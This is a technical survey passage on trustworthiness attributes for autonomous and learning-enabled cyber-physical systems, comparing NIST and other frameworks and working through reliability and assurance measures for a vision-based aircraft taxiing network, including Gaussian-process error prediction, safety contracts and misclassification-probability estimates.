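NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems instead of giving a one-line definition. Such systems are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness and form the base for the other characteristics, while accountability and transparency relate to all the others.

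An early draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorted the characteristics into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. NIST dropped this division in August 2022, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Reliability and fairness therefore now appear in the same list, with no indication that they might differ in kind.

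All five of the concerns in NIST's CPS framework reappear in its AI framework, which adds validity, fairness and characteristics related to openness and responsibility. Both frameworks apply to a car with a perception network. Neither framework is quite settled. NIST still offers version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, but is revising it, according to the framework's web page. NIST is also preparing guidance on applying the framework to critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. In the concept note for that guidance, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list harmonising definitions between AI and neighbouring fields as their first task.

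### Why the lists differ

Máté and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers on autonomous systems agree on what trustworthiness includes. They found 112 candidate works through a manual database search and citation tracking. They then used a language model to help screen 343 records from the IEEE and ACM digital libraries that matched both "trust" and "autonom". This added 16 works, bringing the total to 128. This was a rapid review, which gives up some of the rigour of a systematic review to save time. The keyword screen would also have missed work on the same topics that uses only the terms "dependability" or "assurance".

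The review found agreement on core themes, such as dependability, transparency and security, but no agreed list. The lists range from 5 characteristics to over 40. The 5 are those in the 2004 taxonomy, which adds a sixth, confidentiality, when it includes security. The list of over 40 is from Gol Mohammadi's *Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which the review elsewhere describes as having up to 13 main attributes. Much of the difference in length therefore probably comes from how finely authors divide the subject.

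The review gives four reasons for the disagreement. First, authors define autonomous systems differently. Some include all robots and cyber-physical systems, others only those operating in critical environments. Second, authors worry about different features of autonomy. Those concerned about delegating responsibility to a machine emphasise accountability, and those concerned about systems that keep learning emphasise repeated verification. Third, passengers, engineers and regulators want different things from the same vehicle. Fourth, the stakes and the technology vary, so an aircraft needs verification that a less critical machine does not, and a system with AI components raises questions of bias that a rule-based system may not.

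Most of these are good reasons for lists to differ. A single list for all systems would be too long for a rule-based autopilot or too short for a car that learned to drive from recordings. Problems arise when someone applies a list made for one setting to another without adapting it.

Some of the disagreement, however, is confusion between trust and trustworthiness. Of the 20 selected works in the review's table, six present their attributes as the key to trust, seven as the key to trustworthiness and seven as the key to both.

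### Ability and assessability

Máté and colleagues propose a common core with two "pillars". *Ability* is the system's capacity to do dependably what it is intended to do. *Assessability* is the extent to which stakeholders can evaluate that behaviour and justify their confidence in it. The detailed characteristics come mainly from NIST's AI framework, with its paired entries split up:

- **Ability** comprises validity (the system performs as intended and meets its requirements), reliability, safety, security and resilience.
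- **Assessability** comprises transparency (stakeholders have access to information about the system), explainability (methods exist for clarifying its behaviour), interpretability (people can make sense of that behaviour) and accountability (events can be linked to a legally responsible person or organisation).

Metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability.

Both pillars are *execution-level*: they concern how the system's behaviour relates to the intended behaviour, not whether the intended behaviour is good. Privacy, fairness and other ethical concerns are *specification-level*, because they constrain what the intended behaviour should be. Once developers adopt one of these as a requirement for an application, meeting it becomes part of validity, and showing that the system meets it becomes part of assessability.

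*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, by Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, gives assessability a smaller role in a taxonomy built from four core concepts: trustworthiness, dependability, security and resilience. They drew on the dependable computing, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI research communities, and found many substantial overlaps between them but few formal ones. Following Laprie's later work, they make assessability one of four technologies for resilience (the persistence of dependability under change), alongside evolvability, usability and diversity. They place explainability under assessability and interpretability under usability.

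Treating assessability as one of the two parts of trustworthiness seems better than treating it as a means to resilience. A network that no longer learns and whose environment hardly changes needs little resilience, but its users still need a way to assess it.

Máté and colleagues describe their mapping of the literature onto the pillars as "interpretive coding" and rightly say that it is not proof of convergence. Seventeen of the 20 works have an entry under both pillars, but NIST's CPS framework has a blank under assessability. According to Balduccini and colleagues, however, the framework's assurance activities must produce an assurance case for every concern, with evidence that stakeholders can access. Máté and colleagues seem to have left the blank because they coded only the five concerns and not the rest of the framework.

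### The robot vacuum cleaner

Máté and colleagues apply the model to a robot vacuum cleaner to show how developers might adapt it. For users, the robot is valid if it covers the whole floor and returns to its station, reliable if it does not get stuck, and resilient if it recovers after getting stuck or being stepped on. Máté and colleagues add privacy, because some robot vacuums have cameras, and remove safety, security and accountability, which they consider not directly relevant to users' trust. Certification agencies still need these three attributes, in the form of basic electrical safety, a security analysis and records of who accessed the data.

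The example blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. What owners think about affects their trust, but a vacuum cleaner with a camera that strangers can hack is untrustworthy even if its owner has never thought about hackers. Removing security is especially odd because the new privacy entry requires that camera footage not leak, and security keeps intruders away from the footage.

Máté and colleagues also want stakeholders to confirm that the resulting trustworthiness scores correlate with their perceived trust. But if owners trust the robot too much, an accurate score should be lower than their perceived trust.

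### Lists for machines with bodies

Research on embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, often starts from lists of attributes made for purely digital systems. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) compares 24 elements of governance across digital and embodied AI. Two of them, dataset security and software auditability, carry over unchanged. Seventeen need reformulating; accountability, for example, must now include determining who is liable for injuries and damaged property. The other five have no counterpart in digital AI: physical safety, cyber-physical security, disclosure of the hardware's state, hardware auditability and the circular use of materials.

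Engineers worked on physical safety long before the 2004 taxonomy included it, so it is new only to people who come from digital AI. The principles differ from classical dependability mainly in their breadth. Yang and colleagues arrange them in five categories: robust and safe operation; human-centred values; integrity, privacy and equity; accountability and oversight; and sustainability.

Yang and colleagues also compare their survey with 21 others. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Embodied AI* and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the second of which proposes graded levels of trustworthiness, are closely related to theirs. They judge that both cover governance but not the whole life cycle. Only their own survey fully meets all four criteria, but this is less impressive because they chose the criteria.

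In the table below, "no" means only that a list has no separate entry for the attribute. The last column uses the 24 elements, which Yang and colleagues offer as illustrations.

| Attribute | Avižienis and colleagues | NIST for CPS | NIST for AI | Ramli and Törngren | Máté and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under "control" |
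| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Composite of three attributes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Availability | Yes | No | No | Yes | Within security | No |
| Maintainability | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Resilience | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recovery, under "control" |
| Privacy | Confidentiality only | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the context requires it | Yes |
| Fairness | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the context requires it | Yes |
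| Transparency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Secondary attribute | No | Yes | As auditability | Yes | Yes |
| Sustainability | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Reliability, safety and security appear in every column. Maintainability appears only in the 2004 taxonomy, but it also matters for learned components, because retraining, the usual way to repair one, may change its behaviour where engineers did not intend it to. The nearest substitute is probably continuous learning, in Yang and colleagues' list.

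Even the attributes of dependability are open to dispute. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) reports one proposal to add resilience and agility, and another that merges dependability with security and includes performance and survivability. Equating trustworthiness with dependability is therefore ambiguous without a definition of each.

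### Two tests of the equivalence claim

Suppose an aircraft has taxied 100,000 times without straying from the centreline, but its operator encrypted the logs and lost the key, nobody else watched, and the manufacturer allows no further tests. Like an untested network that happens to work, the aircraft meets the failure-based definition of dependability but not the trust-based one. It also doesn't meet ISO's definition of trustworthiness, because nobody can verify its performance, and it lacks the transparency that NIST's AI framework requires. In the two-pillar model, it has ability but not assessability.

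The equivalence holds in this case if dependability means service that can justifiably be trusted, but not if it means only the avoidance of failures. The case also supports the relational view of trustworthiness, because the aircraft would become trustworthy if somebody found the key, even though nothing inside it would have changed.

A hypothetical delivery robot travels on pavements. Its owner specified that it should film through ground-floor windows and sell the recordings to advertisers. The robot does exactly this and never bumps into anyone, and the owner publishes full documentation.

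The robot is dependable by either definition. Avižienis and colleagues allow for bad specifications, but that allowance does not apply here because the specification describes exactly what the owner intended. The robot does not breach confidentiality, which concerns unauthorised disclosure, because the owner authorised the sale. The safety attribute would exclude some harmful specifications, such as a speed that killed pedestrians, but selling recordings is not catastrophic in that sense.

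The robot is not trustworthy by either of NIST's lists, because both include privacy. Under ISO's definition, the answer is unclear until somebody decides whether the residents are stakeholders and whose expectations prevail. The robot satisfies both of Máté and colleagues' pillars unless its developers or somebody else adopted privacy as a requirement.

Dependability and trustworthiness therefore differ when people dispute the makers' intention. Máté and colleagues say that the equivalence weakens for learning systems, but neither case requires learning, since a programmer could write the filming robot's software by hand. Learning makes both kinds of case more likely, because networks are hard to check and training examples specify behaviour imprecisely.

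### Whether fairness, privacy and benevolence belong on the list

Ramli and Törngren argue for a broad list that adds transparency, fairness and respect for human autonomy to the technical attributes, because cyber-physical systems will control many of the services on which people's lives depend and the risks go beyond safety and availability. A further, practical argument is that developers who do not consider an attribute from the start may have to address it late, when changes are expensive. The attributes also affect one another. For example, encryption and authentication take time, which may delay a function that safety depends on.

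Another reason to include fairness, for systems that perceive people, is that an average error rate can hide a serious difference between groups. For example, if a perception network missed 5% of pedestrians in wheelchairs and 1% of all others, and wheelchair users made up 1% of pedestrians, the overall miss rate would be $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.05$, or 1.04%. This is barely above 1%, even though the network would be five times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as another pedestrian.

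The main argument against a longer list is that it mixes different kinds of questions. Engineers can test whether the network fails to detect wheelchair users more often than other people, but no test can determine how large a difference is acceptable. In Máté and colleagues' approach, somebody has to set a limit for each group, and whether the network meets that limit is then a matter of validity. This works well for the wheelchair example as long as whoever sets the limits thinks to include wheelchair users.

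Lam and colleagues try to keep the list short in another way, by linking the newer concerns to the classical attributes. In their account, privacy reinforces confidentiality, while responsible AI supports safety by reducing bias and harm and supports integrity through fairness and transparency. But this stretches the classical definitions too far. Integrity means the absence of improper alterations, and a network that was biased from the start has not been altered. The filming robot shows the same problem with confidentiality.

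Benevolence is the hardest of these attributes to justify. It comes from a model of trust between people, in which a trustworthy person has ability, integrity and good will towards whoever relies on them. Máté and colleagues object that a system cannot intend good as humans can, and suggest assessing whether its designers had beneficial aims. That seems right, and it makes benevolence an attribute of the company rather than the machine. The company matters to users because their trust in a system depends partly on their trust in the institutions behind it. Ramli and Törngren mention a related criticism that the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI left it unclear whether the trustworthy party was the algorithm or its developer.

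Privacy and fairness are harder to pass on to the company, because they also describe what the machine does to people. Máté and colleagues separate them from execution, which makes clear who has to decide what. But their procedure adds privacy or fairness only if somebody raises it while adapting the model, whereas NIST's AI framework includes both unless a developer decides to leave one out. NIST's default looks safer, since the people behind the ground-floor windows are unlikely to be present when developers adapt the model.

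## How an attribute becomes a measurable quantity

Reliability, safety and security appear on every list of attributes, but none of these words comes with a unit. Before anyone can test whether the taxiing aircraft is reliable, somebody has to decide what to measure. Asaadi and colleagues describe how to get from the word to a number. They define assurance as justified confidence that a system has the dependability attributes it needs, and their method has four steps:

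1. Choose an attribute, such as reliability.
2. State an *assurance property*, which is a proposition or a quantity tied to that attribute.
3. Define an *assurance measure*, which is the probability that the proposition holds or the probability distribution of the quantity.
4. Collect evidence, such as images for which the true distance is known, and calculate the measure from it.

### From the centreline to the camera

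Nobody can test the proposition "the aircraft follows the centreline" without knowing how close the aircraft must stay. Asaadi and colleagues therefore refine it to "the cross-track error stays within the required offset", which is 2 metres for this aircraft. Staying within that offset depends partly on the network's estimates, so the accuracy of those estimates is the property at the next level down.

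| Level | Assurance property | Assurance measure | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The cross-track error stays within 2 metres | Probability that it does | Taxi runs with recorded true positions |
| Network | Accuracy of the estimated cross-track error | Probability distribution of the estimate's error | Images with known true distances |

A distribution is more useful than a single probability because it gives the probability that an error falls within any chosen limit. If the network's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about 68% of them would be within 0.5 metres and about 95% within 1 metre.

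The link between the two levels is an argument, which is weaker than a calculation. Accurate estimates make the aircraft more likely to stay near the line, but a badly tuned controller could still steer it away.

### Accuracy, precision, stability and robustness

Asaadi and colleagues treat the network as a sensor. It should work when needed, and if it is out of order, it should give either no output or an explicit error. A network cannot meet the second requirement alone, since it returns a distance for any image, even one from a covered lens. While the sensor works normally, its estimates should have four properties, which the authors adapt from general definitions for measuring instruments:

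- *Accuracy* is how close the estimates are to the true values over all inputs.
- *Precision* is how much repeated estimates vary for the same input.
- *Stability* is how much the estimates drift over a sequence of inputs, such as the images from one taxi run.
- *Robustness* is how much the estimates vary in response to abnormal inputs.

Precision makes sense for a laser rangefinder, whose readings scatter slightly even when nothing moves. A network that no longer learns has no such scatter on a repeated image, whether it is excellent or useless, so precision has no meaning for a single image. (Machine-learning engineers also use "precision" for something unrelated, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct.)

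The idea becomes meaningful again if the repeated input is a position instead of an image, because the same spot on a taxiway looks different in different light. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues measured this kind of variation in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for the same task. They sorted the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network estimated "straight" for 67.5% of images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.

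### Predicting the network's errors

Calculating the error of an estimate requires the true distance, which is rarely known in operation. Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a second model to predict the network's error on a new image. They used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at new points from its values at known points and calculates how uncertain each prediction is.

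The method assumes that the network makes similar errors on similar images. A *covariance function* expresses this similarity as a number, which falls as two images become less alike. With a single known image, on which the network's error was $e$, the predicted error $\mu$ for a new image and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$\mu = c\,e, \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two images' errors, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the size of error that the analyst expects before seeing any data. Suppose $s$ is 1 metre and $e$ was 0.6 metres:

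| New image | $c$ | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Probability that the error is below 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.60 m | 0 | 100% |
| Similar | 0.8 | 0.48 m | 0.60 m | 80% |
| Very different | 0.1 | 0.06 m | 0.99 m | 68% |

The 68% in the last row comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of $s$, because the Gaussian process relies on the analyst's initial assumptions when an image is unfamiliar.

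With many known images $X$, their errors $E$ and new images $X'$, the same calculation uses matrices of covariances $K$:

$$\mu = K(X',X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}E$$

$$\Sigma = K(X',X') - K(X',X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,X')$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the variances of the predictions. (The formula for $\Sigma$ in the original paper omits the factor $K(X',X)$, which must be a slip, because the matrices would then have incompatible sizes.)

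### The taxiing experiment

Asaadi and colleagues, who first presented the work in 2019, tested the method in a commercial flight simulator. They chose an airport with centrelines of varying quality, some partly obscured, and could change the weather and the time of day. They taxied the aircraft with several software controllers and by hand with a joystick. For each image, they recorded the network's estimate of the cross-track error and the true value from the simulator.

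The network's training images all came from clear weather at noon. The team then ran the network on 5,600 samples from clear and overcast noon conditions and selected 600 of them to fit the Gaussian process. To choose the 600, they compressed the features that the network had extracted, grouped similar ones and drew the samples from the groups.

On other images from the same two conditions, 68% of the network's actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so the paper describes the Gaussian process as reasonably accurate. However, errors outside the wider band matter most for safety, and they were nearly twice as common as predicted (9% instead of 5%).

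The averages also hid poor predictions at the start of one clear noon run of about 1,200 images. Until about the 350th image, the uncertainty was abnormally large, and some of the actual errors still fell outside the two-standard-deviation band. The predictions were good from then on. The paper suggests that the 600 samples may not have covered this part of the conditions well enough.

The predictions of both the network and the Gaussian process became noticeably more uncertain in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm, conditions absent from their training data. The paper concludes that neither model could be trusted there. It suggests using the uncertainty as an alarm, because a rise well above the usual range probably means the aircraft is in unfamiliar conditions. However, the paper does not report how large the network's errors were in either condition, so the experiment does not show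 how well the alarm tracks real danger.

### Limits, and later work

The alarm can miss cases it should catch because the Gaussian process relies on features from the network it is supposed to check. If the network extracts similar features from two very different images, the Gaussian process also treats them as similar. Compressing the features may also discard important information. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that they did not compare other covariance functions or other statistical methods. They had no accuracy requirement to test against, and defined stability and robustness but did not measure them.

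Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation for data as large as images. When Asaadi and colleagues moved on to the whole aircraft in 2020, they replaced their Gaussian process with an ensemble of 280 decision trees.

More recent work confirms that the normal distribution is a poor fit for rare, large errors. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates an aircraft's position by comparing images from its camera with a map of the airport. In 60 simulated test runs, the median cross-track error was 0.07 metres, but the mean was 0.34 metres because the method lost track of the aircraft in some runs. This happened mostly on long, straight stretches without visible markings.

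The system initially described its uncertainty with a normal distribution. The share of true positions that fell inside its confidence regions differed from the stated share by 9.4 percentage points on average. Changing to a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors, reduced this gap to 4.5 points. The best-fitting version has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, so engineers cannot summarise such errors by their standard deviation, as they usually would for an assurance measure of this kind.

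### Burton's safety contract

An error distribution does not settle whether the network is good enough. Burton addresses this with a *safety contract*:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G\bigl(i, M_S(i)\bigr)$$

The output of the machine-learning system $M_S$ must meet the guarantee $G$ for every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$. For the taxiing network, $A$ might be "daylight, dry runway, clean lens" and $G$ "the estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance". This contract puts no requirement on inputs that violate $A$, so developers can make it easier to meet by narrowing the assumptions. Burton therefore requires a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold in operation.

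Nobody can prove such a contract for every possible image. The probabilistic form requires only that the guarantee hold often enough:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M_S(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ \ge\ AC$$

$P(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in the operational profile. The left-hand side is therefore the share of operation, within the assumptions, in which the guarantee holds. This share must reach the *acceptance criterion*, $AC$.

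Since $P$ is unknown, testers usually count the test inputs on which the guarantee fails and divide by the number of test inputs that meet the assumptions. Burton calls the result the *measured failure rate*. It gives every test input equal weight, although the real failure rate depends on the operational profile. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images, and it classified the heading correctly in 70.0% of them. It was correct 95.7% of the time when the aircraft was heading left but only 51.6% when it was heading right. If, in operation, the aircraft headed left 10% of the time, straight 50% and right 40%, the network would be correct only about 64% of the time. It would then meet an acceptance criterion of 65% in testing but not in operation.

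Burton argues that no one can perfectly characterise the input distribution for systems as complex as automated vehicles, and that any failure rate is therefore an approximation. One reason is the number of possible inputs. The taxiing camera's images each contain 216,000 values with 256 possible levels, which allows about $10^{520{,}000}$ different images. Rare conditions are a more practical problem. If a dangerous kind of glare affects one image in a million, a random sample of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none. The distribution also changes over time, for example when an airport repaints its markings, and it depends on the system itself. A new controller that lets the aircraft drift further to the right will give the camera more views from the right.

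An analysis can avoid probabilities by assuming the worst case. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses TaxiNet on the assumption that its estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. This approach needs no input distribution, but a controller that steers by a single camera is unlikely to be safe under that assumption unless something else limits the network's errors.

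Burton proposes combining several kinds of evidence, such as failure rates, robustness tests and monitor performance, each with its own target. Even when every target is met, concluding that the acceptance criterion is met still takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible.

### Grades and probabilities

Many safety assessments produce a grade instead of a probability. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *ordinal* evaluation, which identifies and ranks the ways a system can fail, from *probabilistic* evaluation, which estimates how far it possesses an attribute. Assessors sometimes grade how developers worked, and software integrity levels are largely grades of this kind. A higher level requires more rigorous development, which is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but the level is not an observed failure rate. Arithmetic on grades is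 also invalid, so level 4 does not mean twice as safe as level 2.

A risk grade can also stay the same when the underlying probability changes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* gives an invented example in which operators of the taxiing aircraft relax a safeguard that disengages the learned perception function when it goes wrong. The estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises 49%, from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, but the risk grade remains "4D (Low)". The risk level exceeds the target only when the operators also relax emergency braking, which raises the probability to about 15 times its original value.

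### Variability and ignorance

A probability can describe how much the world varies or how little the assessor knows. The safeguard in the same example failed in 8 of 32 tests before deployment, so its estimated chance of working is 75%. This figure describes variability, since the safeguard sometimes works and sometimes fails. The assessor is also unsure of the 75% itself, because 32 tests are not many. A beta distribution, which is often used to describe an unknown probability, gives this uncertainty a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. More testing would reduce the uncertainty without making the safeguard more reliable. If the safeguard had failed in 80 of 320 tests, the estimate would still be 75%, but the standard deviation would be about 2.4 points.

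The taxiing experiment contains both kinds of uncertainty. The network's errors vary from image to image, but the Gaussian process's uncertainty about any one image comes entirely from not knowing the true distance, and measuring that distance would remove it.

A single figure does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found that single estimates of common machine-learning metrics tend to overstate a model's performance. They recommend calculating probable bounds with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. By the usual rule, 24 successes and 8 failures give 0.71 belief, 0.24 disbelief and 0.06 uncertainty (the parts add up to 1 before rounding). *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to systems already in operation.

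Statistical bounds account for only part of the uncertainty. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their results, but assumed that their images were independent samples from an unchanging distribution. The intervals therefore account for the limited number of images, but not for the possibility that the images were unrepresentative.

### What a stated measure must name

A claim such as "the taxiing system is 99.9% reliable" means little without five further details.

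1. **The system boundary.** Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejected 18% of TaxiNet's images as doubtful. On the rest, its accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The network was the same, but the second figure describes the network together with its check, and it leaves out the images for which the system gave no estimate.

2. **The event counted.** Asaadi and colleagues count a deviation of 2 metres from the centreline as a failure of reliability. Păsăreanu and colleagues use 8 metres, the point at which the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, uses 1 metre. Failure rates from the three studies are not comparable.

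3. **The unit of exposure.** A guarantee that holds for 99.99% of images sounds strict, but at 10 images per second it fails about once every 17 minutes on average. Dividing a target between conditions also needs care. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* starts from one runway excursion per million taxi operations, and allows one per 100,000 in a condition that accounts for 10% of operations. That condition alone then uses up the whole allowance. If nine other conditions of equal size received the same limit, the total could reach ten per million.

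4. **The operational profile.** Prince and colleagues' results come from simulated images of one airport between 9 am and 3 pm. They do not show how the system would perform at night, in bad weather or elsewhere.

5. **The confidence in the figure.** Suppose an operator accepts an aircraft type if it has no more than one excursion in a million operations. A type whose true rate was two per million, twice the limit, would still pass about 41% of the time.

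## Reliability: how often the learned component is wrong

Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and engineers have long experience of measuring it. They measure it either over time or per *demand*, an occasion when the system has to respond.

Over time, the basic quantity is the *survival probability* $R(t)$, the probability that the system delivers correct service without a break until time $t$. The *mean time to failure* (MTTF) is the area under that curve. If the failure rate is a constant $h$ per hour, then

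$$R(t) = e^{-ht}, \qquad \text{MTTF} = \int_0^\infty R(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{h}.$$

A controller with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours has a 99% chance of getting through a 10-hour day, but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 hours.

The basic measure of reliability per demand is the probability of failure, $p$. The chance of surviving $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$, and it takes $1/p$ demands on average to reach the first failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) recommends this measure for systems that act only when some condition arises, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant, but prefers failure rates for software that operates continuously.

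Although a perception network runs continuously, whether it classifies an image correctly depends on the image and not on how long the network has been running, so a probability of error per classification suits it better than a rate per hour. A figure per hour or per trip is still needed for the vehicle, and the conversion is simple only if errors are independent. The earlier example network, which is right on 99.99% of images and processes 10 per second, makes 3.6 errors per hour on average. If the errors were independent, about 3% of hours would contain none, compared with about 90% if the errors came in bursts of 36. Each burst, however, would leave the vehicle without correct perception for 3.6 seconds.

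### How many tests without a failure

Suppose testers submit $n$ independent demands and see no failures. If the true failure probability were $b$ or more, the chance of such a clean record would be at most $(1-b)^n$. The testers can claim a failure probability below $b$ with confidence $C$ once that chance is no greater than $1-C$:

$$(1-b)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-b)}$$

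The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-b)$ is negative. For $b = 0.0001$ and $C = 95\%$, the formula gives 29,956 demands. At 99% confidence it gives 46,050. At 95% confidence, the number of demands is approximately $3/b$, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million demands.

The bound of 0.0001 is realistic. Salako and Zhao use it because it was the target for a hardwired secondary safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software-based primary system had a target of 0.001.

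Here, "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. If the system fails on one demand, the testers need about 47,400 demands in total to make the same claim. If the developers retrain the network to remove the failure, the testers must start again with the new network, unless they can justify reusing some of the old evidence.

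All of this assumes that testers draw demands at random from the operational profile. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares image testing with the life testing of hardware, in which engineers can pick units at random from a production line and run them until they fail. The equivalent for images would be a random sample of everything the camera might see, and the paper describes collecting one as generally infeasible.

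### The probability of misclassification per input

A network may also be much less reliable in some parts of its input space than in others. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore assemble an overall failure probability from many small regions. Their measure is the *probability of misclassification per random input* (pmi):

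$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

$I(x)$ is 1 if the network misclassifies input $x$ and 0 if it does not, and $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ in the operational profile. If an analyst divides the input space into $m$ cells, the integral becomes a weighted sum:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The operational weight of cell $i$, $\mathrm{Op}_i$, is the probability that the next input falls in that cell, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong.

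Suppose a network that classifies the taxiing aircraft's heading meets only three conditions:

| Condition | Error rate | Weight | Contribution to pmi | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Wet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Low sun | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | **0.0132** | 1.00 | **0.0331** |

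Low sun accounts for 5% of the inputs but 76% of the errors. If it becomes three times as common, perhaps because the airline moves its flights to the early morning, the pmi rises from 0.0132 to 0.0331 even though the network is the same. An analyst who is unsure whether the weight of low sun is 0.05 or 0.15 is therefore unsure of the pmi by a factor of 2.5, even with precise measurements of the three error rates.

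*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives a similar example from another field. A language model scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its reliability for a given user depends heavily on which kind of question they ask.

### An example with 62,500 cells

In practice, the weights and error rates are unknown. Dong and colleagues show how to estimate them for a problem that Siemens Mobility set as a public challenge. A network has to sort points in a unit square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

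1. **Divide the square into cells.** The cells should be so small that all points in a cell belong to the same class. From the distances between points of different classes, the team estimated that a cell width below 0.004013 would achieve this. They chose 0.004, which gives 250 by 250 cells, or 62,500.
2. **Estimate each cell's operational weight.** The team used kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded point with a small, smooth hill and adds up the hills. The height of the total at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, is its weight.
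3. **Estimate each cell's error probability.** If a cell contains recorded points, their label is the correct answer for the whole cell. If it contains none, the network classifies random points from the cell and the majority decides. If it contains points of both classes, the team cautiously sets its error probability to 1. For the other cells, they draw random points and count how many the network gets wrong.
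4. **Add up the cells and calculate a bound.** The weighted sum gives the expected pmi, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$. The uncertainties of the weights and error probabilities combine into a variance, $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$, and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + 1.96\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$.

The estimated pmi was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490%. A plain average over the cells, which ignores the operational profile, gave 0.298%. The pmi was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. (The published table lists a variance of 0.000004, but the stated bound follows only if this number is the standard deviation. If it really were the variance, the bound would be about 0.88%.)

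The network's error rate on the test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the pmi. Dong and colleagues take the low average over the cells as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points came from the operational profile, their error rate would also be an estimate of the pmi, and a difference this large would be hard to reconcile with such a narrow bound. The voting in empty cells may explain the difference. If the network is wrong about a whole cell, the majority vote counts its mistake as the correct answer, so the cell is treated as nearly free of errors, and the bound does not account for this.

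### Six assumptions, and what happens with images

The method depends on six assumptions, some of which are hard to justify, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, which presents the first version of the model.

| Assumption | With images |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes are some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it | Uncertain, since new images may reveal a smaller distance |
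| The dataset represents the operational profile | Often false, because developers usually collect similar numbers of each class |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | Holds only if the estimated distance is right |
| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | Fails wherever the network is badly wrong |
| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Doubtful, because natural variations such as lighting have distributions of their own |
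| The cells' weights and error probabilities are independent of one another | Hard to justify, and adopted mainly to keep the mathematics manageable |

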